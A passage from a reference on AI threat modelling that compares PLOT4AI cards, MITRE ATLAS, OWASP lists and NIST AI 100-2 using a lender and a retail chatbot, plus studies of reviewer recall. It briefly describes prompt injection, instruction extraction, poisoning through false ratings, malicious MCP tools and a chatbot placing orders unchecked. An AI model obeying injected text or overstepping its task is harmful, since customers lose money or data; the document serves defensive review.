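Several of these risks overlap with the other Top 10. According to Respan, a software company, OWASP puts a risk on the LLM list when the model is a component inside an application, and on the agentic list when the model is an actor that can call tools, keep information between sessions and trigger further events. Many real incidents fall near the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

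The lender could easily turn a component into an agent without noticing. A model that drafts a letter for a loan officer to check is a component, but it becomes an agent if the lender lets it ask applicants for missing documents, remember their replies and update their files. The project may still call it "the letter tool" and have the old review on file. Giving a model its first tool should therefore trigger a new review that uses both the agentic list and the LLM list.

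Most of the agentic entries involve an attacker, but some don't. A cascading failure, for example, can begin when one agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a document, and other agents accept it and build on it. The lender needs some way to stop the failure from spreading, whether or not an attacker started it.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* mentions another list, the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10, which covers the add-on skills that people install in agents and was still an incubator project in April 2026. OWASP also has its long-established Top 10 for web applications. "We checked the OWASP Top 10" could therefore refer to at least four lists, and a reviewer should ask for the full title and year.

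### The AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is an unranked guide to threats and controls, with more than 300 pages. Rob van der Veer, who works on international standards for AI, founded it in 2022, and it now has over 170 authors. Its *AI Security Overview* contrasts the Exchange with a Top 10, which it describes as more suitable for raising awareness. The Exchange calls the LLM list intentionally incomplete and directs readers who want to secure a particular system to its own pages.

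Its main type of entry is a threat, listed with the controls that apply to it. The threats fall into three groups, based on how an attacker reaches the system. Input threats come through use of the model, development-time threats affect the data or the model before release, and runtime threats are conventional attacks on the running system. Separate parts cover general controls (such as governance), testing, and privacy. The lender would find data poisoning among the development-time threats.

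The Exchange fits the lender's scoring model much better than the LLM Top 10 does, because it covers every kind of AI, including linear regression and hand-written rules. It also helps clarify who is responsible for what. A company that uses a hosted model relies on the supplier for the model and the computers it runs on, but remains responsible for its own application, data and permissions. A company that trains its own model is also responsible for the training data, the evaluation and the decision to release. The lender may do both, with its own scoring model and a hosted one for letters, and the Exchange advises recording these duties separately for each component.

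The project adds entries by continuously editing its guide on GitHub. It screens its authors, accepts suggestions from others, and has no vote or minimum level of evidence comparable to ATLAS's. It claims that the guide represents the consensus on AI security and privacy. This claim has some support, since the project has contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for the AI Act and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. But some of the same people write the guide and the standards, so the two are bound to agree in places.

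The Exchange is large, but it defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, which excludes the old prejudice in the lender's records. Its overview discusses responsible AI and includes a question, to be asked near the start of a project, about who could be harmed. This is more than ATLAS offers, but a team that wants detailed questions about unfairness should also use PLOT4AI.

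The Exchange is 300 pages long, which is too much to read in a design review. In its threat modelling section, a team answers a series of questions about its system and gets the threats that apply, with links to the controls. Unlike a numbered list, this lets the team leave out most of the guide before the discussion starts. However, a wrong answer to one of the first few questions can remove a whole group of threats.

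### Threat Advisor turns the guide into an interview

In 2026, the project added Threat Advisor, an AI assistant that asks these questions itself. According to ReversingLabs, the user describes a system and answers follow-up questions. The assistant then uses the text of the Exchange to identify relevant threats, assess the risk and recommend measures. It is free and runs on NotebookLM, a Google service that answers questions using documents it has been given. Users need a Google account. The Exchange states that their data stays in their own Google workspace, but a bank would want to check that before entering details of an unfinished system.

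Threat Advisor also presents a catalogue as questions, so PLOT4AI is distinctive for its range of subjects and how people use it. PLOT4AI's cards have the same wording for everyone, so a later reader can see exactly what the team considered. Threat Advisor can skip questions that don't apply to a system and follow up on worrying answers, but two people may get different questions about the same design.

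The quality of the result depends heavily on the description. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, points out that the tool can only analyse what people tell it, and that most organisations struggle to describe their own data flows and boundaries. If the lender's developer mentions the web form and the scoring service but forgets the monthly retraining, the assistant may miss the broker's trick. In a card session, a data scientist at the table could correct the omission.

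Jeff Williams, whom ReversingLabs describes as OWASP's founder, calls Threat Advisor an early prototype. He thinks the most serious risks in AI systems are old ones, such as weak authentication and poor access control. He suggests giving the assistant access to the code and technical documents so that it doesn't depend on one person's memory. That might catch the forgotten retraining, but it would also give the assistant much more sensitive material.

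Joshua Marpet of Finite State, another security company, recommends running the interview several times with different wording. This is sound advice because a single run is weak evidence. If the second run adds three serious threats, the lender has learned that the first was incomplete and has no reason to assume that the second is complete.

The tool's output is a conversation, so someone has to copy the findings into the company's own records by hand. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects some companies to shelve valid findings because re-entering them feels like doing the work twice. He likes the tool for small companies without security staff, which can finish it in one sitting, but he warns against using the chat as proof of compliance.

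All these judgements are opinions from people in the security business, who give no figures for how many threats the tool finds or misses. For now, the lender could run Threat Advisor once before its card sessions and compare the result with its 40 selected cards. The team can discuss any threat without a matching card in the 15 minutes it has set aside for threats outside the deck. It should save the whole conversation with its date, since the guide changes continuously and the assistant may answer differently next month.

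Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's new Knowledge Graph for searching ATLAS and a planned AI agent that will draw on it.

### How the resources compare

| | PLOT4AI 2.0 | MITRE ATLAS | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of entry | A question card | A technique or sub-technique | A broad kind of risk | A broad kind of risk | A threat with its controls |
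| Needs an attacker? | No | Yes | Usually, but not for misinformation, for example | Usually, but not for cascading failures, for example | Yes for most security threats; not always for privacy |
| Rule of inclusion | Barberá's judgement, drawing on more than 200 sources | Evidence from research, a realistic demonstration or a real incident | Ten places, filled by expert vote and checked against incidents | Ten places for the risks that OWASP considers most critical | Anything relevant to AI security and privacy, as screened authors see it |
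| Order | Eight categories, with marks for development phases | By the attacker's goal, without a ranking | Ranked | Ranked | By how the attacker reaches the system, without a ranking |
| Measures offered | Recommendations on the card | General mitigations linked to techniques | Mitigations in each entry | Mitigations in each entry | Detailed controls for each threat |
| Intended user | A mixed design team | Security specialists who test, defend or track attacks | Developers, architects and security teams | People who build or secure agents | Practitioners in security, privacy, engineering, testing and governance |

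## Matching card findings to ATLAS and OWASP entries

Security teams often want the findings of a card session expressed in ATLAS or OWASP terms, to compare them with their other work. A customer-service chatbot is a better test of this than the lender's scoring model, because OWASP wrote its best-known AI list for applications like it. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, Barberá (2025) does a full risk assessment of such a chatbot. Barberá prepared the report as an outside expert for the European Data Protection Board, after a request from the Croatian data protection authority. The Board states that it did not produce the report and does not necessarily share the views in it.

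### The chatbot and its risks

The company in the example sells kitchen equipment and wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The chatbot uses a language model from an outside supplier, which runs in the cloud and has had extra training on company data. Barberá lists nine data flows, which come down to these:

- A customer logs in and enters a name, an email address, preferences and a question.
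- The chatbot checks the text and sends it to the model.
- If the question calls for it, the system searches the customer database and company documents and gives the model what it finds. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- The model writes a personalised answer.
- The system stores the customer's preferences and may pass a little anonymised data to outside services, such as marketing tools.
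- Customers rate the answers, leave comments, and can ask the company to correct or delete their data.

She also notes in her description of the architecture that the chatbot's workflows can include placing orders. This doesn't appear in any of the nine flows, so a team working only from the flows could easily miss that the chatbot can spend a customer's money.

To identify risks, the company gathers people from engineering, security, privacy and design, and if possible customers and civil society groups. They pick the risk factors that apply, such as a customer database that nobody has validated. Then they go through the data flows again with two lists of privacy risks from the same report. Barberá names LINDDUN and her own deck, PLOT4AI, as libraries that a team could use here, but she uses neither. Her lists deal specifically with privacy in language models, and PLOT4AI 2.0, which added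 threats for generative AI, appeared a month after she completed the report, so leaving it out is hardly a judgment against the deck. She calls any ready-made library a starting point and tells teams to keep asking what else can go wrong.

The group ends up with eight risks. Three are weak protection of personal data, wrongly treating training data as anonymous, and harm to people's fundamental rights. The other five are failures to meet legal duties: ignoring people's rights over their data, using data for new purposes, keeping it indefinitely, sending it abroad unlawfully, and collecting too much. None of these five needs an attacker, so ATLAS doesn't cover them, and no entry in the OWASP list clearly fits them.

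Barberá then scores the eight risks with invented numbers. All eight have a low probability. Their average severity would be "limited", but under her rules the highest score on certain criteria sets the level, and every risk scores 3 out of 4 on one of those criteria. All eight therefore count as high risks, so the company knows it has to act on all of them, but the ratings do not help it decide which to address first.

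### Ten cards answered for the chatbot

*Auditing AI systems in practice*, a chapter of checklists for auditors, reprints the first 27 cards of PLOT4AI's 2022 deck. The ten cards below come from those 27. Some belong to two categories, and together they cover seven of the deck's eight. The table paraphrases the cards' questions. The system is Barberá's, but some of the missing checks in the findings are invented.

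The ATLAS names and numbers come from the comparison of attack lists in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). Some of the names contain "ML", where MITRE now tends to write "AI", so it is safer to look up a technique by its number. The matches were made for this reference and have not been checked by MITRE, OWASP or Barberá.

| Card and category | Question in brief | Finding for the chatbot | Nearest ATLAS technique | Nearest OWASP LLM 2026 entry |
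|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Technique & Processes | Is our data complete and trustworthy? | Nobody has validated the customer database, so the chatbot may give wrong answers about orders. | None | Misinformation |
| 8, Technique & Processes | Can we keep feeding the model data once it runs? | Ratings and comments may go into retraining, and nobody checks that they are genuine. | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Data and Model Poisoning |
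| 9, Technique & Processes | Does a person need to oversee automatic decisions? | The chatbot can misread a question and place an order before any employee sees it. | None | Excessive Agency |
| 12, Technique & Processes | Are our data sources legitimate? | The company does not know what data the supplier trained the model on. | ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Supply Chain |
| 16, Accessibility and Non-compliance | Do users need a way to seek redress? | A customer who buys the wrong part on the chatbot's advice has nobody to complain to. | None | None |
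| 19, Accessibility and Unawareness | Could users misunderstand the system's messages? | A customer may take a wrong guess about using an appliance safely for the company's considered advice. | None | Misinformation |
| 20, Accessibility and Safety | Could the product be hard to learn? | Customers who are not used to chatbots may give up before they find the safety instructions. | None | None |
| 21, Identifiability & Linkability | Can the model's data be linked to individuals? | The extra training used customer records, so an outsider could test whether a certain person's record was among them. | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
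| 23, Identifiability & Linkability | Could we reveal something a person has not chosen to share? | An answer may contain details from another customer's record. | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 24, Security | Do we need to attack the system ourselves as a test? | Nobody has tried whether a customer's message can override the chatbot's instructions. | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt Injection |

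Eight of the ten findings have an OWASP match, and five of those eight also have an ATLAS match. Two findings match neither. The three that match only OWASP's list (cards 2, 9 and 19) can occur without an attacker. The two catalogues therefore cover the same attacks, and OWASP's list covers more of the findings mainly because it includes false output and models with too much freedom.

Small changes in wording would alter the count. Barberá's own concern is that the feedback data could introduce bias when the company retrains the model. If the team recorded that concern for card 8, with no one sending false ratings, ATLAS would have no match and the OWASP match would be doubtful. The mistaken order under card 9 matches no ATLAS technique, but it would be prompt injection if an attacker hid an instruction in a document to make the chatbot place the order.

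The missing category is Ethics & Human Rights. Its cards would probably have produced more findings without a match, so eight out of ten likely overstates the match rate for the whole deck.

PLOT4AI cards 24, 25 and 26, on security testing, APIs and data storage, list ATLAS among their sources. They cite the whole catalogue without naming a technique, so a developer who follows the reference still has to find the relevant entries.

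### From the OWASP list back to the cards

Matching the cards to the catalogues covers only threats that the team has already found. To show what the cards might miss, the next table lists the ten OWASP entries and, for each one, any card that would prompt it, again from the first 27. A card prompts an entry "directly" if its question raises the problem, and "indirectly" if a team could identify the problem through discussion or the card's recommendations.

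| OWASP LLM 2026 entry | What it could mean for the chatbot | Card that would prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | A customer's message makes the chatbot ignore its instructions. | 24, indirectly |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | One customer sees another's address. | 23, directly |
| Excessive Agency | The chatbot places orders when it only needs to answer questions. | 9, indirectly |
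| Supply Chain | The supplier's model or its training data is unsafe. | 12, directly for data |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody sends false ratings to change later answers. | 8 or 12, indirectly |
| Unbounded Consumption | Somebody sends thousands of long questions and the company pays for them. | None |
| Misinformation | The chatbot invents a warranty condition. | 2 or 19, indirectly |
| Hidden Context Exposure | The chatbot reveals its operating instructions. | 25, indirectly |
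| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The document search returns text that the customer should not see. | 26, indirectly |
| Improper Output Handling | A web page runs code that the chatbot wrote into an answer. | None |

Eight of the ten entries have a matching card, as in the other direction, but only two have a card that leads directly to the entry. The six indirect matches depend heavily on what the team members already know. The question on Card 24 is whether the team needs to attack its own system. Someone who already knows about prompt injection will think of it at once, but a team that has never heard of it could answer "yes, before launch" and move on. The advice on Card 25 is not to put secrets into the commands a team sends to an API. This would also help with hidden instructions if someone notices that a chatbot's instructions may contain a password.

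Anyone who makes such a table knows both lists, so the cards look more helpful than they would be to a team that knows neither. On the other hand, only four of the first 27 cards have security as their main category. According to *Auditing AI systems in practice*, the full 2022 deck also covers data poisoning and attacks that extract information from a model. Version 2.0 may well include a direct question about prompt injection. The two gaps in these 27 cards are therefore weak evidence of gaps in the whole deck, but a team that works through the deck from the front until time runs out could end up with the same gaps.

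The cards and catalogues overlap most on where data comes from, who can change it and who can see it. The card findings without an OWASP entry are about customers who need help or redress, while the entries without a card are about the surrounding software and running costs. A security engineer would probably have raised the software and cost problems without any list, but might not have thought of the customer with the wrong part.

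### Why matching is hard

Entries differ greatly in how much they cover. Kiribuchi and colleagues, from Japan's AI Safety Institute and its host agency, sorted attacks on AI systems into eleven types and matched these to ATLAS and a NIST catalogue. Their "prompt injection" type corresponds to four ATLAS techniques and six NIST entries. Two of those four ATLAS techniques fit better outside OWASP's prompt injection entry. Extracting a model's operating instructions is closer to Hidden Context Exposure, and planting text in documents that a model retrieves is closer to Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Both ways of sorting are reasonable. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify by how the attack works, whereas several OWASP entries describe what goes wrong.

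Even within ATLAS, matching a finding to a technique rather than one of its sub-techniques can change the evidence level a team cites. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts the highest evidence level, "realized", but rates its sub-technique for acquiring datasets only "demonstrated". A team that cites the broader technique for a finding about datasets overstates the evidence.

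One threat can also fall under several entries. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool passes inspection and later changes its behaviour. They found that it fits several categories in OWASP's agentic list, but none precisely. If the kitchen company connected its chatbot to a delivery service's tool, and the tool began to collect customers' addresses for someone else, one reviewer might file this under supply chain vulnerabilities and another under tool misuse. Their counts for those categories would then differ, although they had reviewed the same design.

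Shen and colleagues also give an example of a forced match. A malicious tool can carry a description that misleads the model into calling it. The nearest entry in ATT&CK, ATLAS's older counterpart, is supply chain compromise, although the mechanism is quite different. They stand to benefit from finding such problems because they are proposing their own catalogue, and they compare frameworks using ATT&CK, although ATLAS would have been a fairer test. The example is still a useful warning, since a team that relied on this match would check the tool's supplier and never look at its description.

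Their rules for combining threats are also useful for card findings. They merged two candidate threats if both the root cause and the point of attack were the same, and split a candidate if it contained different mechanisms or needed different measures. By these rules, the findings from cards 2 and 19 should stay separate even though both match Misinformation, because the company fixes one by validating its database and the other by changing how the chatbot words its answers.

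Those two findings also show that a match can link a cause to an effect. An unvalidated database is a cause of false answers, which are the effect that Misinformation describes. Published tables also contain such matches. Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer, which changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to NIST's entry on model extraction, which means copying a model. Rowhammer is a method of attack, and a copied model is one thing an attacker can gain from it. Someone who read only the NIST entry might limit how many questions a user can ask without protecting the hardware.

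It helps to record whether each finding is the same as the entry, narrower, broader, a cause of it, an effect of it, or not a match. For card 2, the team would write "cause of Misinformation". The note takes a few seconds to write, and the engineer can see from it that the measures in the OWASP entry may not repair the database.

### Using published crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one catalogue or deck to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, standards from NIST and ISO, and the EU's AI Act. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also expanded the mappings in the 2026 list itself, which refer to ATLAS, NIST, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Once the company has matched a finding to Excessive Agency,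 it can look up the related entries instead of working them out again.

The OWASP crosswalk starts from OWASP's vulnerabilities, so it cannot include the finding that customers have no route to redress. A company could have a control for every row and still miss a threat like this one. Unlike the tables above, the crosswalk is meant to show which controls address a risk and where an organisation has gaps. A link from a vulnerability to an article of the AI Act means that the law is relevant to it, whereas a link to an ATLAS technique suggests a way to carry out an attack.

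The tables by Kiribuchi and colleagues are narrower and more technical, and they also show where an entry in one list has no match in another. The researchers found no ATLAS entry for five of their attacks, including Rowhammer and the inference of private attributes of people in the training data. They found no NIST entry for code injection or for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to change a model's behaviour. The comparison with ATLAS dates from 2025, so a reviewer should search the current version before reporting such a gap. MITRE now numbers ATLAS versions by year and month, such as 2026.07.

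Small errors can add up when a team chains crosswalks together. Card 23, for example, produced the finding that an answer may contain details from another customer's record. Its OWASP match is Sensitive Information Disclosure. An equally good ATLAS match for that entry is inferring whether a record was in the training data, which in turn matches membership inference in NIST's catalogue. Each step looks sensible, but the chatbot's problem was a search in the live customer database and did not involve training data. At each step, the team should check whether the new entry still describes the original finding.

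Some references list resources without matching their entries. For example, the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* includes PLOT4AI, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy in its overviews of AI security threats, which helps readers find these resources.

### NIST AI 100-2 and the MIT AI Risk Repository

The NIST catalogue in these comparisons is AI 100-2, a report on attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them. Its 2025 edition draws on more than 400 publications and includes a glossary. The report separates predictive systems, such as the lender's scoring model, from generative ones, such as the chatbot. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the attacker's objective: to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information, misuse the system, or compromise its supply chain.

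This makes it useful for looking up what a term means and how an attack has developed in research. But Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that sorting by objective creates duplicates. Model poisoning appears under three different numbers, and the entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe the same attacks with different aims. A team that counts matched NIST entries may therefore count one attack three times. Because the catalogue is about attacks, it is no more useful than ATLAS for the finding about the customer without redress.

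The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. Slattery and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a review of existing work, a database and a taxonomy of risks from AI in general. Barberá cites it when she mentions external risk libraries. Unlike ATLAS, it is more useful for preparing a review than during the session, because a general description of a risk does not tell a developer which part of the chatbot to examine. Someone preparing a review could use it to check that the selected cards do not leave out a whole subject, or to look for an entry that matches a finding the security catalogues do not cover.

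A finding that still has no match after a search of the Repository may be valid. It may be specific to the company's product, such as advice that recommends a part for the wrong oven.

### A working order for cards and catalogues

The chatbot suggests an order in which each resource does the job it is best at:

1. Draw the diagram and establish what kind of AI the system contains. Add anything the system can do, such as placing orders, even if the data flows do not show it. MITRE labels many ATLAS techniques as relevant to predictive, generative or agentic AI, which helps narrow the search later.
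2. Hold the card session without any catalogue codes. Write each finding as a sentence about a part of the diagram.
3. After the session, have one security specialist match the findings to OWASP entries and, where there is an attacker, to ATLAS techniques. Record the catalogue's version and the kind of relation, and write "none" where nothing fits.
4. Bring the ten OWASP entries back to the group and ask of each where it could occur in the diagram. At three minutes per entry, this takes half an hour.
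5. For the most serious attacks, use ATLAS to work out the attacker's steps and a crosswalk to find controls.
6. Keep all the findings in one list, with the same rules on owners and deadlines whether or not they have a code.

The card session comes before findings are matched to ATLAS and OWASP codes because a catalogue changes what people look for. If the table has a column for ATLAS techniques from the start, a finding such as "a customer has nobody to complain to" looks like a mistake because no technique matches it. A loan officer or a customer representative also has little to contribute to a discussion about whether something is AML.T0024 or AML.T0057.

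A team could reasonably start with the OWASP list instead. Security specialists who already know the list could go through it in half an hour, then spend the card session on everything else. This avoids repeating the same threats and would probably have brought up prompt injection sooner than card 24. It works if the same people stay for the cards, because a review that ends with the OWASP list could miss harms to the company's customers.

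Teams are most likely to skip the fourth step, because matching their existing findings already feels like using the catalogue. But matching cannot add new threats. In the chatbot example, the unlimited bill and the code in the chatbot's answers came up only when going through the OWASP list.

Barberá's eight risks suggest another check for systems that process personal data. Her privacy lists cover how long the company keeps data and whether it sends any abroad. None of the ten card findings covers either issue, and neither does the OWASP list, so comparing the two would not reveal the gap. The company could add suitable cards to its selection, use LINDDUN GO, or go through her lists with a privacy specialist.

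### When one resource is enough

Cards alone are enough when a competent security review of the same system already exists, or when the question is about harm without an attacker. For example, the lender needs its loan officers, a lawyer and some data to decide whether its old lending decisions are a fit basis for a model, and an ATLAS code would add nothing to that decision. Cards are also enough for a first conversation about a product that has no design, because a specialist has nothing to attack yet.

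An OWASP list alone is enough for a technical change to a system that has already had a wider review. If the kitchen company moves its product manuals to a different search database, the developers can go through the ten entries and concentrate on the few that the change affects. They should use the cards again if the new database also contains customers' complaints, since the change then affects people as well as software.

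ATLAS alone suits security specialists who are planning a test attack or investigating an incident, when they already know that somebody is acting against the system. NIST AI 100-2 alone may be enough for a researcher to define an attack. Neither works well alone for a design review with a mixed group.

The chatbot needs both cards and catalogues because it is open to every customer and can read their records and place orders. An attack could do much less harm to a simpler version that searched only public manuals, stored nothing and could not place orders. A short selection of cards and the OWASP list would be enough to assess that version in one afternoon.

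None of these combinations replaces an assessment that the law requires. EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and Barberá concludes that the chatbot's risk factors justify starting one. The AI Act can also require some organisations that evaluate creditworthiness to assess effects on fundamental rights, which would concern the lender. The card findings are useful for both assessments. Those marked "none" are often the most relevant, because they describe what happens to people without an attack.

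## How well reviewers find threats with cards

A team can miss most of the threats in its system even if it chooses a suitable deck, holds both sessions, and matches its findings to ATLAS and OWASP entries. To measure how many threats a team misses, researchers compare its findings with a reference list, which experts usually draw up by analysing the same system.

### Scoring a review

Suppose a panel of experts has identified 20 threats in the lender's system, and the lender's deck has cards for 15 of them. A team reviews the system with the deck and names 12 threats. Nine are valid and appear on the panel's list. These numbers give three percentages:

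- Library coverage is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. It describes the deck and would be the same if the team had never opened the box.
- Recall is nine out of 20, or 45 percent. This is the share of the system's threats that the team found.
- Precision is nine out of 12, or 75 percent. This is the share of the team's findings that are valid.

The team missed 11 of the 20 threats. Five of the 20 have no card, so at least six of the missed threats did have one. The team may have discarded those cards, run out of time or given the wrong answers. A bigger deck would not have fixed any of these problems, and it would have left less time for each card.

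Two other teams could use the same deck on the same system and get very different scores:

| Team | Threats named | Valid threats | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team above | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| A cautious team | 5 | 5 | 25% | 100% |
| A suspicious team | 40 | 16 | 80% | 40% |

The cautious team has perfect precision because it named only the obvious threats. The suspicious team found far more threats, but somebody has to investigate and reject 24 of its findings. For a system that decides who can borrow, 24 wasted checks are probably better than one serious threat that nobody noticed. This is true only up to a point, because people stop reading a list when most of its entries turn out to be wrong.

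The panel can also be wrong. Suppose it rejected the finding that busy loan officers accept every score, but the finding later proves correct. The system then has 21 known threats, and the first team found ten of them. The team's recall rises to 48 percent and its precision to 83 percent, although its review has not changed. Published scores have the same weakness, so it matters who wrote the reference list and how.

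### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

The largest relevant study compared STRIDE, the Security Cards and a method called Persona non Grata. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University ran it in 2015 and 2016. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports that the study had more than 250 participants, from students new to software or security to working professionals.

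In Persona non Grata, reviewers invent specific attackers and work out what each one would do. One of Mead's examples is Mike, a contractor who takes revenge on a town that refused to hire him by releasing sewage into its parks. She based his story on a real case in Australia.

The participants worked in teams on two systems, an aircraft maintenance app and a drone. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to the other. Professionals had identified the types of threat that a good review should find. The researchers measured how many of these types each method uncovered and how often individual teams reported them. The comparison covers 13 teams that used STRIDE, 23 that used the Security Cards and 17 that used Persona non Grata.

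The Security Cards uncovered the most threat types, but results varied considerably from team to team. In a later evaluation of twelve methods for the SEI, Shevchenko and colleagues wrote that the cards can help identify almost all threat types but produce many false positives. Persona non Grata gave few false positives and the most consistent results, but it found only a subset of threats. Results varied greatly among teams using STRIDE.

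However, no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The Security Cards could still uncover almost everything, because a method gets credit for a type of threat if any of its teams reports it. If 23 teams each found a different third of the threats, the cards would score very well even though every team missed two thirds. A company normally has one team, so it should worry about the result for individual teams.

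The false positives are also uncertain. Mead writes that threat types outside the experts' set "may be false positives or just unusual." The Security Cards encourage people to think of unusual attacks, so using a list from professionals as the reference probably puts the cards at a disadvantage.

Mead concluded that the Security Cards and Persona non Grata would work better together. The SEI built a hybrid in which a group brainstorms with the cards, describes possible attackers, and then drops those who are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack. Dropping them should remove some false positives, but Shevchenko and colleagues report that the study of the hybrid was inconclusive.

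These results apply only partly to PLOT4AI. Its closed questions supply the threats, whereas teams using the Security Cards had to invent them. The study did not test closed questions, but teams that answer the same ones should at least differ less in which subjects they consider. Their false positives will more often be real problems that don't apply to the system under review, and less often far-fetched attacks.

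The subject matter also differed, since the SEI looked for attackers' abilities and goals in two systems that it did not choose for their use of AI. The study does not show whether any of the three methods would help a team find the old prejudice in the lender's records. The finding most likely to carry over to AI systems is that one team, working once, misses many threats.

### What reviewers miss with a full catalogue

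The best numbers on missed threats come from a study of STRIDE without cards. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students analysed a system for a newspaper publisher to produce and sell digital editions. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home.

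Each team drew a data flow diagram, matched its parts to the STRIDE categories, and used a catalogue of 12 "threat trees", which branch from a general threat into specific ones, to look for threats. A threat counted as correct if it matched an entry in the catalogue, applied to the system and had a realistic description. Two experts independently scored the reports from the first two years and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats. In the third year, the system already had some security controls, and one expert scored the reports.

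| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Average size of the diagram | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average working time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes the time teams spent writing up the threats. Including that time lowers the rate to 0.9. The hours are the combined working time of a team's members, so 25.1 hours is close to the 24 person-hours the lender plans for two card sessions. At 0.9 threats per hour, the lender would find about 22 correct threats. This is only a rough estimate, because six people discussing one card work differently from four students who can divide up the catalogue.

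In the first two years, an average team reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Most teams did worse than this average, and eight of the ten found 37 percent or less of the threats. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52.

Recall was only 36 percent, even though the students had the threat catalogue in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the report, so the library covered 100 percent of the counted threats by definition. The study is therefore a baseline for reviews that use a library but no cards.

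In the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service, the researchers looked for particular threats that the students kept forgetting but found none. They got the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams. The tree for denial of service alone has 20 specific threats, including its references to other trees. Cards could help, since a group deals with one at a time and can see how many remain. But a group that rushes through the last 40 cards of PLOT4AI may be just as overwhelmed.

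The number of correct threats a team found had no clear relation to the hours it worked. Teams that rated the search as more difficult found more threats. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A team's confidence is therefore poor evidence of a good review, and finding the search easy may even be a sign that the team missed threats.

The third year gives some reason to think the method was worth the effort. Before using STRIDE, all four teams neglected the authentication requirements, even though their instructions mentioned them explicitly. Afterwards, they considered hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and how customers could tell that they were dealing with the real publisher. There was no comparison group, so some of this improvement may have come from looking at the system a second time.

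A second team is valuable if different teams miss different threats. Two teams that each find 36 percent of the threats would together find 59 percent if their findings were statistically independent. The overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both have missed. Suppose one group at the lender finds nine valid threats, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. The same method gives 9 × 8 / 4 = 18 threats here. The two groups have found 13 between them, so about five remain.

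The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap. The groups also have to work separately, and if they use the same deck, they may both miss threats that the deck leaves out. Still, this is one of the few ways to estimate recall without an expert's list. If the two groups agree on only one or two findings, the lender knows that neither review was close to complete.

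### LINDDUN GO and a controlled test of prompts

LINDDUN GO resembles PLOT4AI more closely than STRIDE does, but its evaluations provide little evidence about recall. *UsersFirst in Practice* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LINDDUN GO's developers tried it with students and ten professionals and asked them how understandable the cards were. The developers did not compare them with a group that had no deck. Sørensen's trial of Elevation of MLsec also collected students' opinions and did not report how many threats they found.

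The electric-car charging study in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* comes closer to a test because it included a deliberate privacy flaw. In one version of the system, an outside company received households' detailed electricity data and forecast their use, while in the other the local energy community did the forecasting. The three analysts recognised the first version as worse and also found privacy threats they had not expected.

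The analysts call the completeness of the analysis one of the deck's main advantages, but they had no independent list of threats to check this against. They had also planned the flaw themselves, so they knew what to look for. The same three linking cards applied to both versions and drew attention to the right place. The analysts saw a problem only in the first version because they had assumed that the energy community could be trusted with the data and the outside company could not.

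An earlier study of the full LINDDUN method, which the same paper cites, found that students' results were satisfactory for correctness but less so for completeness, which matches the pattern for STRIDE. Applying either result to a chatbot requires some caution because Liao and colleagues point out that LINDDUN does not fully account for the privacy risks of generative AI.

Question cards need a test like the one Li and colleagues ran on UsersFirst, their list of 28 ways in which privacy notices and choices can fail. They gave 26 people with privacy experience or graduate training 80 minutes to find problems with the privacy notices and choices in a fictional product. Half the people reviewed a shopping app for glasses, and the other half reviewed a smart television. The researchers randomly decided who would receive UsersFirst, and everyone could use what they already knew.

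Each UsersFirst entry has a definition, questions for the analyst and examples, much like a question card. One entry covers misleading visual design, such as a cookie switch that is grey even when it is on. People with the list found more than twice as many relevant threats in one scenario and 50 percent more in the other, without a corresponding loss of precision. The scenarios contained only 18 of the list's 28 threat types, so participants could have lost precision by reporting types that weren't there.

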